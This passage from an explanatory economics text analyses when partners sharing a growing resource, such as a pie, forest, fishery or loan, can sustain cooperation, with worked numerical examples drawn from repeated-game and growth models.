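The left side is the most the players could ever jointly get, which is the present pie, received for ever, plus the value of all future growth. The gain from a grab depends on π, but the value of future growth doesn't, because each contribution adds the same amount to a large pie as to a small one. With δ = 0.95, the inequality fails once the pie in the example exceeds about 311, and after that the players cannot both keep contributing. A similar comparison rules out a lone contributor when the pie is large enough.

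This limit is higher for more patient players, at about 1,591 for δ = 0.99, but patience stops helping once the players anticipate the limit. When the pie is one step below it, they know that nobody will contribute after this period, so no promise of later cooperation can reward a contribution now. Whatever they get this period they will also get in every later period. The factor 1/(1 − δ) therefore appears on both sides of the comparison between contributing and grabbing, and cancels out. This leaves the one-period comparison, which favours grabbing, so growth must stop one step earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, down to a pie small enough for the players to contribute out of immediate self-interest. This argument also undid cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, except that here the last round comes when the pie reaches a certain size.

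Patience does not change the size at which the pie stops growing, but more patient players lose more when it stops because they value the lost growth more. In the example, the equilibrium is as bad for the players as permanently cutting their first-best payoffs by 6 percent if δ = 0.5, 80 percent if δ = 0.95 and 96 percent if δ = 0.99.

### Unequal shares

The threshold (ω/κ)s − ω is lower for a player with a smaller share, who gains less from a bigger pie but just as much from a grab. Suppose the players in the example start with three quarters and one quarter of the pie. Both contribute for two periods, and then the player with the smaller share starts grabbing while the other keeps contributing alone. The pie still reaches 8.5, but it takes six periods instead of four, and by then the shares are equal.

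Inequality can also raise the limit if the pie is already fairly large at the start. From a pie of 6.5, players with equal shares contribute once and stop at 8.5. If one of them starts with 15/16, that player goes on contributing for four periods, and the pie reaches 10.5. By then the larger share has fallen to 11/16. (Delgado-Vega and Lee state this result for a range of starting sizes that is empty with these numbers, probably because of a misprint, but their rule for when each player contributes gives it directly.)

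The more unequal pair therefore grows more slowly but ends up with more in total. Delgado-Vega and Lee show that very patient players have the highest total payoff under the greatest inequality, and very impatient players under the least. If the pie starts at 6.5, the most unequal split gives a higher total payoff than the equal one once the discount factor exceeds about 0.54. But a player with half the pie would never agree to take the smaller share without compensation, because they would end up with 5/16 of 10.5, or about 3.3, rather than half of 8.5, or 4.25.

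Limits on grabbing are easier to agree on once the pie has stopped growing. In the original example, the pie stops at 8.5, but it would grow to 16.5 if a grab shifted only 1/32. Players already stuck at 8.5 would both gain from such a limit, so they have a reason to adopt it. While the pie is still growing, a player who expects to profit from grabbing may object.

### How robust is the halt?

Delgado-Vega and Lee find that growth still halts when they relax several assumptions. The pie stops at the same size if one player is more patient than the other. Growth halts if contributions add less and less as the pie grows. It also halts if grabbing becomes harder in a larger pie, unless it becomes harder so quickly that κπ, the amount a grab can shift, stops growing. In an example where players can split their effort between contributing and defending their share, making ever smaller contributions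 does not keep growth going either. Gradual steps can help partners cooperate in other models, but here they only limit how much the pie can grow before the fighting starts.

The result is much more fragile if fighting does damage. Suppose that the pie shrinks by a fraction d in every period in which both players grab, through neglect or through the conflict itself. Delgado-Vega and Lee prove that growth still halts if

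d < κ(1 − δ)/[δ + (1 − δ)κ].

With κ = 1/16 and δ = 0.95, this covers only losses below 0.33 percent per period. With δ = 0.99, the limit is 0.06 percent. Few lawsuits, strikes or price wars cause losses that small. When conflict destroys a lot, a version of the folk theorem for games with a changing state applies, and growth need not halt.

A rough calculation shows why. If conflict destroyed 10 percent of a very large pie each period, a player with δ = 0.95 who grabbed and then fought forever would get about 3.9 times the current pie in total, while a player who cooperated would get at least 10 times the current pie. The original result holds only if a fight deprives the players of future growth and nothing else.

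Delgado-Vega and Lee find some support for their mechanism in advertising, where firms can promote the whole industry or attack each other. Cigarette advertising mostly enlarged the market between 1914 and 1940, when the industry was growing rapidly, but had become combative by the 1960s. Fast-food chains made the same switch in the early 1980s, but a source from the time attributed it to slow growth in the industry. The chains may have been running out of new customers, which would explain the switch at least as well as the prize having become too big.

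### Why the models disagree

We can compare the models by dividing the value of staying by the value of defecting at different sizes. A plan is safe only where this ratio is at least 1. We calculated the figures below from the two papers' equations and the 1996 example.

| Model and plan | At a smaller size | At a larger size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Growth trap with driftwood, first-best plan | 0.96 (400 tonnes) | 1.16 (very large forest) |
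| Olson case, holding the forest constant | 1.25 (50 tonnes) | 0.93 (107 tonnes) |
| Fixed additions to the pie, both contribute for ever, δ = 0.95 | 4.5 (pie of 8.5) | 0.92 (pie of 1,000) |

In all three models, the prize for defecting grows roughly in line with the stock, but the loss from a breach grows at different rates. In the driftwood example, a raider always keeps the same small income, so a breach destroys a larger part of a partner's future when the forest is larger. In the Olson case, the forest's growth per tonne falls as the forest gets larger, so the future allowances fall behind the prize. In the model with fixed additions, future growth is worth the same amount at every stock size, so it falls behind the prize much faster.

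If this explanation is right, growth should not halt when each contribution enlarges the pie by a fixed percentage. Delgado-Vega and Lee confirm that growth can then continue forever if the percentage is large enough, though not so large that the players' total payoffs become infinite. With equal shares, κ = 1/16 and δ = 0.95, about 0.3 percent per contribution is enough. If each contribution adds 1 percent, staying is worth 1.45 times as much as defecting, regardless of the size of the pie, as in the linear forest. Delgado-Vega and Lee doubt that such growth is realistic and cite research suggesting that new ideas are getting harder to find.

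In the table, the pie stops growing at 8.5, even though endless cooperation would be worth 4.5 times as much as defecting at that size. The Olson partners, by contrast, reach the size at which their ratio falls to 1, because their cooperation continues after growth stops. They must still refrain from felling the forest, and each would lose an allowance by raiding it. Once the pie stops growing, its players have nothing left to protect by cooperating, because the pie needs no upkeep and each can defend a share alone. They know this in advance, so they have no reason to cooperate in the period before, however patient they are.

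## When do patience and punishment restore first-best growth?

Partners who care enough about the future have little reason to give up a growing forest for one big haul. In the linear forest, a little more patience makes the first-best safe. The pie in the last model is an exception, because its growth halts however patient the players are. How much patience the partners need depends on what happens to a raider after the raid. Punishment may fail because the partners would rather forgive, or because the raider can escape it.

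### The patience threshold in the forest

We can find the threshold exactly when e = 0.5, as in Benhabib and Rustichini's numerical example. They do not derive it themselves, so this is a new calculation from their equations. Let z stand for δ²a. Under the first-best, z is the fraction of output that the partners leave standing, and each of them takes (1 − z)/2. If we put this share into the earlier formulas and set y = 1, the values of staying and of raiding become

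V = √[2/(1 − z)] and D = √[(1 + z)(2 + z)].

Staying is worth at least as much as raiding if 2 ≥ (1 − z)(1 + z)(2 + z). Multiplying out the right side and simplifying gives z² + 2z − 1 ≥ 0, so the first-best is safe exactly when

δ²a ≥ √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

In the example, δ²a is only 0.349. With a = 3.3, the partners need a discount factor of about 0.354 instead of 0.325. If a period lasts 25 years, they need to value next year's timber at 95.9 percent of today's instead of 95.6 percent.

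More patient partners also want to invest more, so first-best growth at the threshold is 37 percent per period rather than 15. Each partner takes 293 of the 1,000 tonnes. A raider would take 586 at once, which is twice the allowance, compared with 1.76 times at the original discount factor. The extra patience raises this ratio, but it adds even more to the value of future allowances.

The forest grows under the first-best plan only if δa is above 1. When e = 0.5, the plan is safe from defection if δ²a is at least 0.414; other values of e change this threshold. Since δ²a equals δ times δa, every first-best plan with growth is safe once δ reaches 0.414. When δ = 0.325, the forest grows but the plan is unsafe only if a lies between 3.08 and 3.92. In the example with Bénabou's parameters, where the loss was about 20 percent, the discount factor would have to rise from 0.4 to 0.422 to make the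 first-best plan safe.

Partners can also pass the threshold by responding faster. If they notice a raid sooner, while yearly discounting and growth stay as they were in the 25-year reading of the example, the period gets shorter and δ and a both move towards 1. The product δ²a reaches 0.414 when a period lasts about 21 years, so partners who responded within a year would be far above the threshold.

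These figures assume that a raid leads to the scramble. If the partners can threaten only the Markov equilibrium, the same kind of calculation gives

δ²a ≥ (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

With a = 3.3, the discount factor must then be at least 0.433. Between 0.354 and 0.433, the partners can reach the first-best only if they can threaten a punishment harsher than the Markov equilibrium. Above 0.433, either threat is enough.

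### Why more players need not need more patience

Adding a third firm to a shared market raised the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3. The effect can be different when players share a growing stock, because having more players also makes a breakdown of cooperation more damaging.

Levhari and Mirman's 1980 article on a "fish war" studied countries that catch fish from a common stock. A simple version has n players, and the benefit of a catch is its logarithm. The stock is y before fishing, and whatever the players leave grows by a factor a. Under the first-best they together take the fraction 1 − δ, so the stock grows by the factor aδ. In the Markov equilibrium, each player takes the fraction 1 − δ of what the others leave. Solving for equal shares gives a share of (1 − δ)/[n − (n − 1)δ] each, and a growth factor of

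aδ/[n − (n − 1)δ].

With a = 2.4 and δ = 0.5, the stock grows by 20 percent per period in the first-best outcome. In the Markov equilibrium, it shrinks by 20 percent per period with two players and by 78 percent with ten.

Suppose that a breach of the first-best leads to this equilibrium. (The scramble would be a much stronger threat here, because a catch of zero is infinitely bad with logarithmic benefits.) The threshold below is also a new derivation. If a raider could keep the remaining stock alone afterwards, the raid would be as good as multiplying first-best consumption by 1 + (n − 1)δ for ever. Having to share the stock in the Markov equilibrium divides this by 1 + (n − 1)(1 − δ), raised to the power δ/(1 − δ). Taking logarithms, the first-best is safe if

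[δ/(1 − δ)] × ln[1 + (n − 1)(1 − δ)] ≥ ln[1 + (n − 1)δ].

If we divide both sides by δ, each side has the form ln[1 + (n − 1)x]/x, with x = 1 − δ on the left and x = δ on the right. This expression falls as x rises. The condition therefore holds exactly when 1 − δ is no larger than δ, which means

δ ≥ 1/2,

whatever the number of players and however fast the fish grow.

| Discount factor | Players | Raid multiplies consumption by | Punishment divides it by | Net effect of defecting |
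|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.37 | +2% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 4.60 | 3.45 | +33% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.66 | −3% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6.40 | 9.87 | −35% |

Moving from two players to ten raises both the temptation to defect and the punishment for defecting. It makes defection much more attractive to impatient players and much less attractive to patient ones, but it doesn't change which players want to defect. But in the market with three firms, a price war already leaves each firm with nothing, so adding a firm cannot make the punishment worse.

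This result depends on the non-cooperative outcome getting worse as players join. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models populations that overuse a common resource without the threat of later punishment. The resource level falls as the number of greedy populations grows, but in some cases it stays above zero. In those cases, the threat of returning to the non-cooperative outcome would eventually stop getting harsher as more populations join.

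### Slow detection and the number of groups

A punishment can start only after somebody notices the breach. Lindner and Strulik include this delay in their continuous-time model, where benefits are also logarithmic. A group that defects consumes the fraction ρ of the stock per year instead of its agreed ρ/n. After T years, all the groups switch to the Markov equilibrium. Defection pays if

ln n > (1 − 1/n) + (n − 2 + 1/n) × exp(−ρT).

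The left side is the gain from the larger share. The first term on the right is the loss from slower growth while the group defects, and the second is the loss from even slower growth once all the groups defect. The factor exp(−ρT) is the weight a group puts on payoffs at the time the punishment starts.

Lindner and Strulik prove that defection never pays if this weight is at least 1/2, the same number as in the fish war. They treat n as a continuous variable, however, and the threshold is lower if n must be a whole number. Defection then pays only when the weight is below 0.386 for two groups, 0.324 for three and 0.283 for four. If ρ is 10 percent per year, two groups can tolerate a delay of about 9.5 years, three groups 11.3 years and four groups 12.6 years. With a delay of 12 years, a society of two or three groups cannot enforce the first-best, while a society of four or more can.

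Having more groups helps here, unlike in the fish war, because each extra group lowers growth during the punishment by another ρ. The loss from punishment therefore rises roughly in proportion to the number of groups, while the gain from defecting rises only with the logarithm of that number. Lindner and Strulik use this to explain why some studies find property rights least secure in countries with an intermediate degree of ethnic division. They assume that all groups are the same size, so we cannot infer from their result what one dominant group would do.

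Lindner and Strulik acknowledge that the delays needed to break cooperation are long. They report that much shorter delays are enough with other benefit functions, although in those cases they can calculate the effect only numerically. They also suggest that newspapers, radios and telephones might support growth by spreading news of a breach.

### Partners who would rather forgive

In all these models, the punishment hurts the innocent as well as the raider. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players who can talk to each other would carry it out. After a breach, the innocent player could propose overlooking it and continuing to cooperate, and both would gain by agreeing. Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out, because it only requires that no player wants to abandon the punishment alone.

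In the forest, this objection can undo everything that patience achieves. Suppose that the partners respond to a raid by sharing the remaining trees equally under the first-best plan. With e = 0.5, the value of staying squared is still 2/(1 − z), while the value of raiding squared is now

(2 + z − z²)/(1 − z).

Since z lies between 0 and 1, raiding is always worth more, so partners who are certain to forgive each other cannot sustain first-best growth at any discount factor.

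The partners need a punishment that the innocent one wants to carry out. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players into a situation where both would strictly prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. They show that two sufficiently patient players can achieve a given pair of payoffs with such a plan if a suitable punishment exists for each player. The punishment must keep the offender below the agreed payoff, even if the offender makes the best possible reply to it, and must give the other player at least their own agreed payoff.

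The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 6, −1 and 0 meets both conditions. After a breach, the offender does penance by cooperating for one round while the innocent player defects, and then both return to cooperation. The innocent player gets 6 in that round instead of 4, and so would lose by forgiving the offender at once. A player who defects and then does penance gets 6 − δ over the two rounds, compared with 4 + 4δ for cooperating in both, so the penance deters defection if δ is at least 0.4. The offender accepts the penance if δ is at least 0.2, because refusing only postpones the return to cooperation. The players therefore need to be a little more patient than under the threat of permanent defection, where a δ of 1/3 was enough.

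Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The mistake doesn't affect the one-round penance, which we checked directly. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that in almost every finite two-player game, sufficiently patient players have at least one efficient plan that is weakly renegotiation-proof. Efficiency only means that no other plan would be better for both players, so this plan need not be the one they would have chosen.

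Partners who share a forest can impose a similar penance by dividing the timber unequally after a raid. Benhabib and Rustichini do this in a model where the benefit of timber equals the amount consumed, and leaving more than 1,000 tonnes standing adds too little growth to be worth the wait. Suppose each of the first 1,000 tonnes left standing grows to 3 tonnes, and δ is 0.8. Under the first-best, the partners start each period with 3,000 tonnes, leave 1,000 standing and take 1,000 each, which is worth a discounted total of 5,000 to each partner.

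If one partner raids the forest, the partners let it recover, but the raider's allowance is then only 300 tonnes per period while the other takes 1,700. Once the forest is back at full size, the raider's allowances are worth 1,500 in total, the same as half the timber in a scramble. The threat is therefore as harsh for the raider as a scramble, but the innocent partner gets 8,500 instead of 1,500 and would lose by returning to equal shares. Benhabib and Rustichini show that this works when δa is above 2. Their proof does not cover the example with 15 percent growth, where the benefit of an extra tonne falls as consumption rises.

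### Exclusion from credit

Lenders can punish a borrower without destroying anything, by refusing to deal with them again. Azariadis and Kaas (2008), in *Credit and Growth Under Limited Commitment*, ask when this threat is enough for first-best growth. In their model, many producers with logarithmic benefits each draw a new productivity every period. A fraction π of them draw the highest productivity, A, which turns one unit of capital into A units of output. In the first-best outcome, everyone else lends all their savings to these most productive producers, and the economy grows by the factor δA.

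A borrower who defaults keeps a fraction m of the output and can never borrow or lend again. The first-best is enforceable exactly when

m ≤ π × (A/G)^(δ/(1 − δ)),

where G is the geometric mean of all the productivities, weighted by how often producers draw them. If only a few producers have the best technology, each must borrow a lot, which makes default tempting. This is why π appears on the right side. The other factor measures what a defaulter loses by relying on their own productivity in every later period. It is larger when producers are more patient and when their productivity varies more.

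Suppose one producer in ten draws a productivity of 1.15, the others draw 1.012, and δ is 0.95. First-best growth is then about 9 percent per period. It is enforceable if defaulters can keep no more than 89 percent of their output, so courts that recover as little as 11 percent can be enough. With δ = 0.9, the limit on what defaulters can keep falls to 28 percent.

These figures depend on exclusion being permanent. Azariadis and Kaas assume a credit authority that can block any new loan to a defaulter and seize any savings the defaulter lends out. If defaulters could return to the market at once, the second factor would disappear and the condition would be m ≤ π, which is 10 percent in the example, however patient the producers were. We can extend their equations to an intermediate case where an excluded producer has a one in ten chance of returning each period, so exclusion lasts ten periods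 on average. The condition then holds only if defaulters can keep at most 21 percent. Most of the deterrence in the example therefore comes from losses more than a few periods away, which a defaulter avoids by finding a new lender.

Even when the first-best is enforceable, the economy may not reach it. If lenders offer little credit, access to the credit market is worth less, so borrowers have less to lose by defaulting and lenders are right to be cautious. Azariadis and Kaas prove that a low-growth equilibrium of this kind can exist alongside the first-best. In the example, if defaulters keep 85 percent of their output, the best producers might be able to borrow nine times their own funds, as the first-best requires, or only about 31 percent of their own funds. In the second case, the economy shrinks by about 2 percent per period, even though technology, patience and courts are the same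 in both cases.

### Why the folk theorem may not apply

The ordinary folk theorem covers only games that stay the same from round to round. In a stochastic game, payoffs depend on a state, such as the size of a forest, that the players' actions can change. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extends the theorem to many such games. The extension requires conditions on how the state can change, and a growing stock can violate them.

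Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) explain the main condition, irreducibility, in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*. A game is irreducible if no single player can prevent it from eventually moving from any state to any other. The present state then has little effect on the distant future, so as players become more patient, the payoffs they can achieve and the punishments they can impose become almost the same in every state. A deviation cannot permanently change what players can promise or threaten, so the reasoning for ordinary repeated games still applies. Fudenberg and Yamamoto extend the result to players who see only noisy signals of each other's actions.

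Patience may make no difference if the game can enter an absorbing state, which it can never leave. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma once and then enter a state in which nothing they do affects their payoffs. Both will defect, however much they care about the future, because their choice today cannot affect it. Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that absorbing states can also support chains of backward reasoning that have no counterpart in an endlessly repeated game.

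Some models of growth satisfy the condition. Fudenberg and Yamamoto mention one in which firms gain know-how by making sales and lose it by forgetting, so a firm can return to a lower level. But the forest violates the condition, because a single raider can empty it and an empty forest never grows back. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's theorem also assumes a finite number of states, whereas a forest that grows for ever passes through infinitely many sizes.

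Their theorem also lets the discount factor approach 1 while the chance of a change of state in each period stays the same. This describes players who become more patient, but not players who respond faster, because a shorter period also leaves less time for the state to change. In *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, Pęski and Wiseman (2015) prove a separate folk theorem for shorter periods.

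Partners may still be able to sustain the first-best in a game that violates these conditions. The linear forest is not irreducible, but partners who are patient enough can sustain its first-best by threatening to empty the forest for good. Players in the pie-sharing game can't make a similar threat, because fighting over the pie destroys nothing.

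## How should partners time investment and reward?

The partners in the linear forest gain nothing by changing their terms over time, because the best safe plan that treats them equally is a constant share. In many other partnerships, one side risks more than the other. A lender hands over money before the borrower repays any of it, and a company that builds a factory abroad cannot move it home. The party that could keep the money or the factory has more reason to stay honest if most of its reward is still to come. Delaying that reward makes more investment safe later, but the partners often invest less at first.

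### Paying the tempted party later

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied agreements between a principal, who must honour the current period's terms but can leave afterwards, and an agent, who can break the terms at any time. One of his examples is a lender and a borrower. The numbers below are ours.

A loan of L produces an output of 20√L and costs the lender L, if we ignore interest. The best loan is 100, which produces 200 and leaves a gain of 100 to divide. The borrower has no other money, so they cannot repay more than the output. A borrower who refuses to repay keeps the whole output but earns nothing in later periods. The lender is therefore safe from default only if the relationship is worth at least 20√L to the borrower whenever they hold a loan of L.

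Suppose first that the lender only breaks even, so the borrower repays L every period and keeps the rest. The loan is safe if

(20√L − L)/(1 − δ) ≥ 20√L, or equivalently L ≤ 400δ².

With δ = 0.6, the best loan of 100 is safe. With δ = 0.4, the largest safe loan is 64.

A lender with all the bargaining power earns more by starting with a small loan, because a small reward is enough to keep a borrower who holds little from leaving. It could lend 100 at once when δ = 0.6, but it would then have to let the borrower keep 80 per period, worth 200 in total.

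| Discount factor | Terms | First loan | Second loan | All later loans |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | Best for the borrower | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | Best for the lender | 14 | 39 | 100 |
| 0.4 | Best for the borrower | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.4 | Best for the lender | 8 | 51 | 64 |

In the second row, the first loan produces 75 and the borrower repays all of it. The second loan produces 125, of which the borrower keeps 5. From the third period on, the borrower keeps 80 out of 200. At each date, staying is worth exactly as much to the borrower as defaulting.

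The reward comes late because a delayed reward gives the borrower a stronger reason not to default. Suppose the lender takes 6 more this period from a borrower with discount factor δ = 0.6 and promises 10 more next period. The borrower is just as well off today, but next period has 10 more to lose by defaulting, so the lender can safely offer a larger loan.

Ray proves that this pattern holds in general. If the incentive constraint matters, every efficient self-enforcing agreement reaches, after a finite number of periods, a continuation that is best for the party who could renege. With δ = 0.4, the loans therefore settle at 64 and the lender ends up breaking even, whoever had the bargaining power at the start. With δ = 0.6, the incentive constraint leaves slack at the first-best loan, so the lender can keep earning 20 per period.

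With δ = 0.6, the slow start reduces the total gain from 250 to 202.5, or by 19 percent. The risk of default only partly explains the delay, since the borrower's best terms involve none. The lender starts small because it wants a large share of the gains and the borrower cannot pay for the relationship in advance. In a similar example with an employer and a worker, Ray shows that if payments have no lower limit, the agreement reaches the worker's best terms in the second period.

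A lender who has promised to reward a borrower later may also be tempted to end the relationship early. In the second row, the remaining relationship is worth 127.5 to the lender at first but only 50 by the third period. If the lender could replace the borrower at no cost, it would start again with a new one. Ray acknowledges that efficient agreements could not change over time in that case. They could if replacing the borrower were expensive, or if future borrowers saw how the lender treated earlier ones and punished it for breaking its promises.

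A multinational company faces a similar decline in its prospects. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* describes a host country that could gain by seizing a foreign company's investment but would then attract less future investment. In the published version, Thomas and Worrall (1994) found that the company's expected future returns decline over time. They relate this to the "obsolescing bargain", the political economist Raymond Vernon's observation that terms shift towards the host country once a company has invested.

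### When both partners invest

The lender could lend safely because only the borrower could seize the investment. If both partners invest and each can seize the other's investment, delaying one partner's reward may tempt the other to leave. *Dynamic Relational Contracts with Credit Constraints* (Thomas and Worrall, 2010) shows that the best agreement still delays the reward of at most one partner, who may at first invest more than the efficient amount.

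In the paper's numerical example, each partner's investment produces a separate output. If the relationship breaks down, each partner seizes the other's output and loses their own. In rescaled units, the efficient investments are 100 for the first partner and 300 for the second, but the discount factor of 1/3 is too low to sustain them. Under the best constant agreement, the partners invest 44 and 133, and their joint gain is 11 percent below the first-best.

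Now suppose that the second partner has all the bargaining power. Solving Thomas and Worrall's equations for this case gives the following path:

| Period | First partner invests | Second partner invests |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 108 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 47 | 131 |
| 3 and later | 44 | 133 |

The first partner consumes nothing in period 1, so they can give up more only by investing more. Investing eight units beyond the efficient amount loses little, for the same reason that slight overcutting does in the forest. The extra output goes to the second partner, who promises a larger reward in return. With that reward at stake, the first partner can be trusted not to seize the output of a large investment in period 2. Thomas and Worrall write that the first partner invests efficiently in the second period, but their equations give an investment of 47, not the efficient 100.

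In the model, the two partners provably never both overinvest in the same agreement, and a partner who is the only one to invest never overinvests. The agreement always settles down after a finite time. From then on, either both partners invest efficiently, or both invest too little and are barely willing to stay. In the example, a discount factor of 1/2 is enough for efficient investment.

### Starting small with a stranger

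So far, each partner has known how patient the other is. Two articles by the economist Joel Watson (1999 and 2002) deal with partners who don't know each other's motives but can choose how much to put at stake. Starting with a small deal lets them learn about each other's motives while risking little.

We can show this with the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets −1. Suppose one player in four is patient, with δ = 0.5, and the rest are impatient, with δ = 0.1. Impatient players will defect sooner or later. Two patient players who recognized each other could cooperate forever, which would be worth 8 to each.

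If strangers play for full stakes at once, a patient player who cooperates expects

¼ × 8 − ¾ × 1 = 1.25,

while one who defects expects ¼ × 6 = 1.5. Even patient players therefore defect, and cooperation never begins.

Now let them play the first round for a fraction s of the stakes and all later rounds for the full stakes, if both cooperated. A patient player who cooperates expects

¼ × (4s + 4) − ¾ × s = 1 + 0.25s,

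and one who defects expects 1.5s. Cooperation is better if s is at most 0.8. The first round should not be too small, however. If it is, an impatient player will cooperate once in order to defect when the stakes are higher. In this example, impatient players defect immediately as long as s is at least 0.12.

With s = 0.8, two patient players who meet get 7.2 each instead of 8. They give up this 10 percent to screen out impatient players. The rarer patient players are, the smaller the first round has to be, but some size works however rare they are. If only one player in ten is patient, the first-round stakes can be anything from about 5 to 36 percent of the full amount. Laboratory experiments have since tested whether people build trust this way.

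Starting small also punishes people who leave one partner for another. Ray considers a market in which borrowers who default can find new lenders who know nothing about their past. A defaulter loses almost nothing by starting again if relationships begin on terms that are good for borrowers, but if they begin with small loans and full repayment, the defaulter has to go through that stage again. Ray therefore expects that when information about past behaviour gets worse, markets where lenders have most of the bargaining power are the most likely to survive.

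### Contributions that nobody can take back

Partners who know each other well may still need to contribute in steps if they cannot take back what they put in. Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas analysed this problem in a 2002 article on gradualism and irreversibility.

Two partners each want the other to contribute 100 to a shared project. Each unit costs the contributor 1 and is worth 2/3 to each partner, so it produces a net gain for the pair but a net loss for the contributor. If both contribute everything at once, each gains 33. If one withholds while the other contributes, the one who withholds gains 67, and the other has nothing left to withhold in return. Therefore, neither will contribute.

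If they contribute in steps, each can respond to a missed step by stopping. Withholding a step of size x saves x/3, since the contributor gets back only two thirds of the cost. It also loses the net gain of 1/3 per unit on all later steps. A step is therefore safe if it is no larger than the discounted sum of all the later steps:

x(t) ≤ δx(t+1) + δ²x(t+2) + δ³x(t+3) + …

If each step is a fraction q of the one before, the right side is x(t) × δq/(1 − δq), so the condition holds only if δq is at least 1/2. With δ = 0.9, each step can be as small as 0.556 times the one before, which gives steps of 44, 25, 14, 8 and so on. After five steps the partners have contributed about 95 percent of the total. There can be no last step, because each partner would withhold it. The partners lose 11 percent of the possible gain because of the delay.

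In this example, a partner who defects can gain only from the next step, because nobody can seize what the partners have already contributed. In Delgado-Vega and Lee's model, a player could grab a share of the whole pie built so far, so taking smaller steps did not keep it growing.

The contributions approach the full amount here because every unit up to 100 is equally valuable. Lockwood and Thomas show that if the value of further contributions falls smoothly, the partners stop short of the efficient level however patient they are. We can see why by letting b be the value of one more unit to each partner. The efficient level is where b has fallen to 1/2, since two partners together then just recover the cost. But near that point, later steps bring almost no joint gain, while anyone who withholds a unit still saves about half its cost. Repeating the calculation with b in place of 2/3 shows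 that contributions stop where

b = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, this is 0.526. It gets closer to 0.5 as the partners become more patient, but reaches 0.5 only if they don't discount the future at all.

### Growing with other people's money

A poor country or a young firm can grow faster if outsiders finance its investment. But outsiders will hold back if they expect the country or firm to keep the capital and stop repaying. Marcet and Marimon computed how much this problem slows growth in a model with a manager, who owns the technology and dislikes risk, and an investor, who doesn't mind risk. The manager can leave with the capital at any time, but must then finance all later investment alone.

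Both have a discount factor of 0.95 per year. The manager starts with a capital stock of 1, and diminishing returns eventually end growth at a stock of about 2.5. Random shocks affect how productive investment is.

| Financing | Average output growth, first 15 years | Gain over self-finance, as a permanent rise in consumption | Average long-run capital |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-finance | 2.88% | 0 | 2.51 |
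| Outside finance, limited commitment | 2.91% | 0.38% | 2.53 |
| Outside finance, full commitment | 3.90% | 3.84% | 2.53 |

Under full commitment, the manager borrows heavily at the start and the economy grows about one percentage point faster, so output is roughly 15 percent higher after 15 years. Under limited commitment, almost all of the extra growth disappears.

Even without enforcement, the investor can insure the manager against bad years, which accounts for the 0.38 percent gain. Aguiar and Amador (2011), in *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation*, point out that without shocks, the economy under limited commitment would grow exactly as if it had to finance itself. A manager who owed more than they still expected to receive could keep the capital and stop paying, so the investor could not make them a net loan.

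As in Ray's theorem, the contract moves in favour of the party who could leave. More capital makes leaving more attractive, so the investor finances less when the manager is likely to be tempted soon. Whenever the manager is about to leave, the contract permanently raises their consumption. After enough increases, the manager never wants to leave again, and investment is the same as under full commitment. The investor would like to cancel the increases once the temptation has passed, but a manager who expected this would not have stayed for them.

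The growth gap is therefore temporary. It closes because returns diminish, which limits the value of walking away to a level that the manager's consumption can eventually match. The manager still loses most of the benefit of outside finance, because that benefit comes from borrowing while capital is scarce.

### Paying down debt before investing

In Aguiar and Amador's model, a government can default on its foreign debt and seize the income from private capital. The more it owes, the more it gains by defaulting, so investors in a heavily indebted country expect it to seize their income too. The country has to pay down its debt before it can credibly promise not to seize the income from a large capital stock. This explains why countries that grow quickly might also send money abroad, although standard theory predicts they would borrow. Aguiar and Amador find that among developing countries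 between 1970 and 2004, those that grew faster tended to improve their government's net foreign position, while private capital had a weak tendency to flow in.

How fast a country pays down its debt depends on its politics. Several parties compete for office, and each prefers money to be spent while it governs. Let θ be the value a party puts on spending when it is in power, relative to the value it would put on it without knowing who will be in power. In the simplest version, holding office does not improve a party's chances of governing next term, benefits rise in proportion to spending, and a government that breaks its promises can take all capital income. The tax on capital income under the best self-enforcing plan then follows the rule

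next term's tax = (1 − δR) + δR × (1 − 1/θ) × this term's tax,

where δ is the citizens' discount factor and R is 1 plus the interest rate at which the country borrows, both per term of office. The tax measures the distortion, since first-best investment requires a tax of zero.

Suppose θ is 3 and the tax starts at 30 percent. The table compares citizens who are as patient as the foreign lenders (δR = 1) with citizens who are slightly less patient (δR = 0.95).

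| Term | Tax if δR = 1 | Tax if δR = 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 13% | 20% |
| 4 | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 6% | 16% |
| Long run | 0 | 14% |

If θ were 1 and the citizens were as patient as the lenders, the tax would fall to zero in the second term. With θ above 1, a government that cuts spending to pay down debt gives up money it values highly and leaves the benefit to a successor it may not like. If it has to cut too much, it will prefer to default, so the best plan spreads the repayment over many terms.

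Aguiar and Amador also calibrated a version with diminishing benefits and five-year terms. With θ = 3, the country closes 27 percent of its remaining income gap each term, halving the gap in about 11 years. With θ = 7, it closes 11 percent per term and takes about 30 years to halve the gap. In both cases it eventually reaches the first-best, because the citizens are as patient as the lenders.

Debt relief lets a country skip part of this process but doesn't change where the country ends up. Unconditional aid works less well because a government would still receive it after a default, so it makes both defaulting and keeping the agreement more attractive. If benefits rise in proportion to spending, the country consumes all of the aid and grows no faster.

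### Which delays come to an end?

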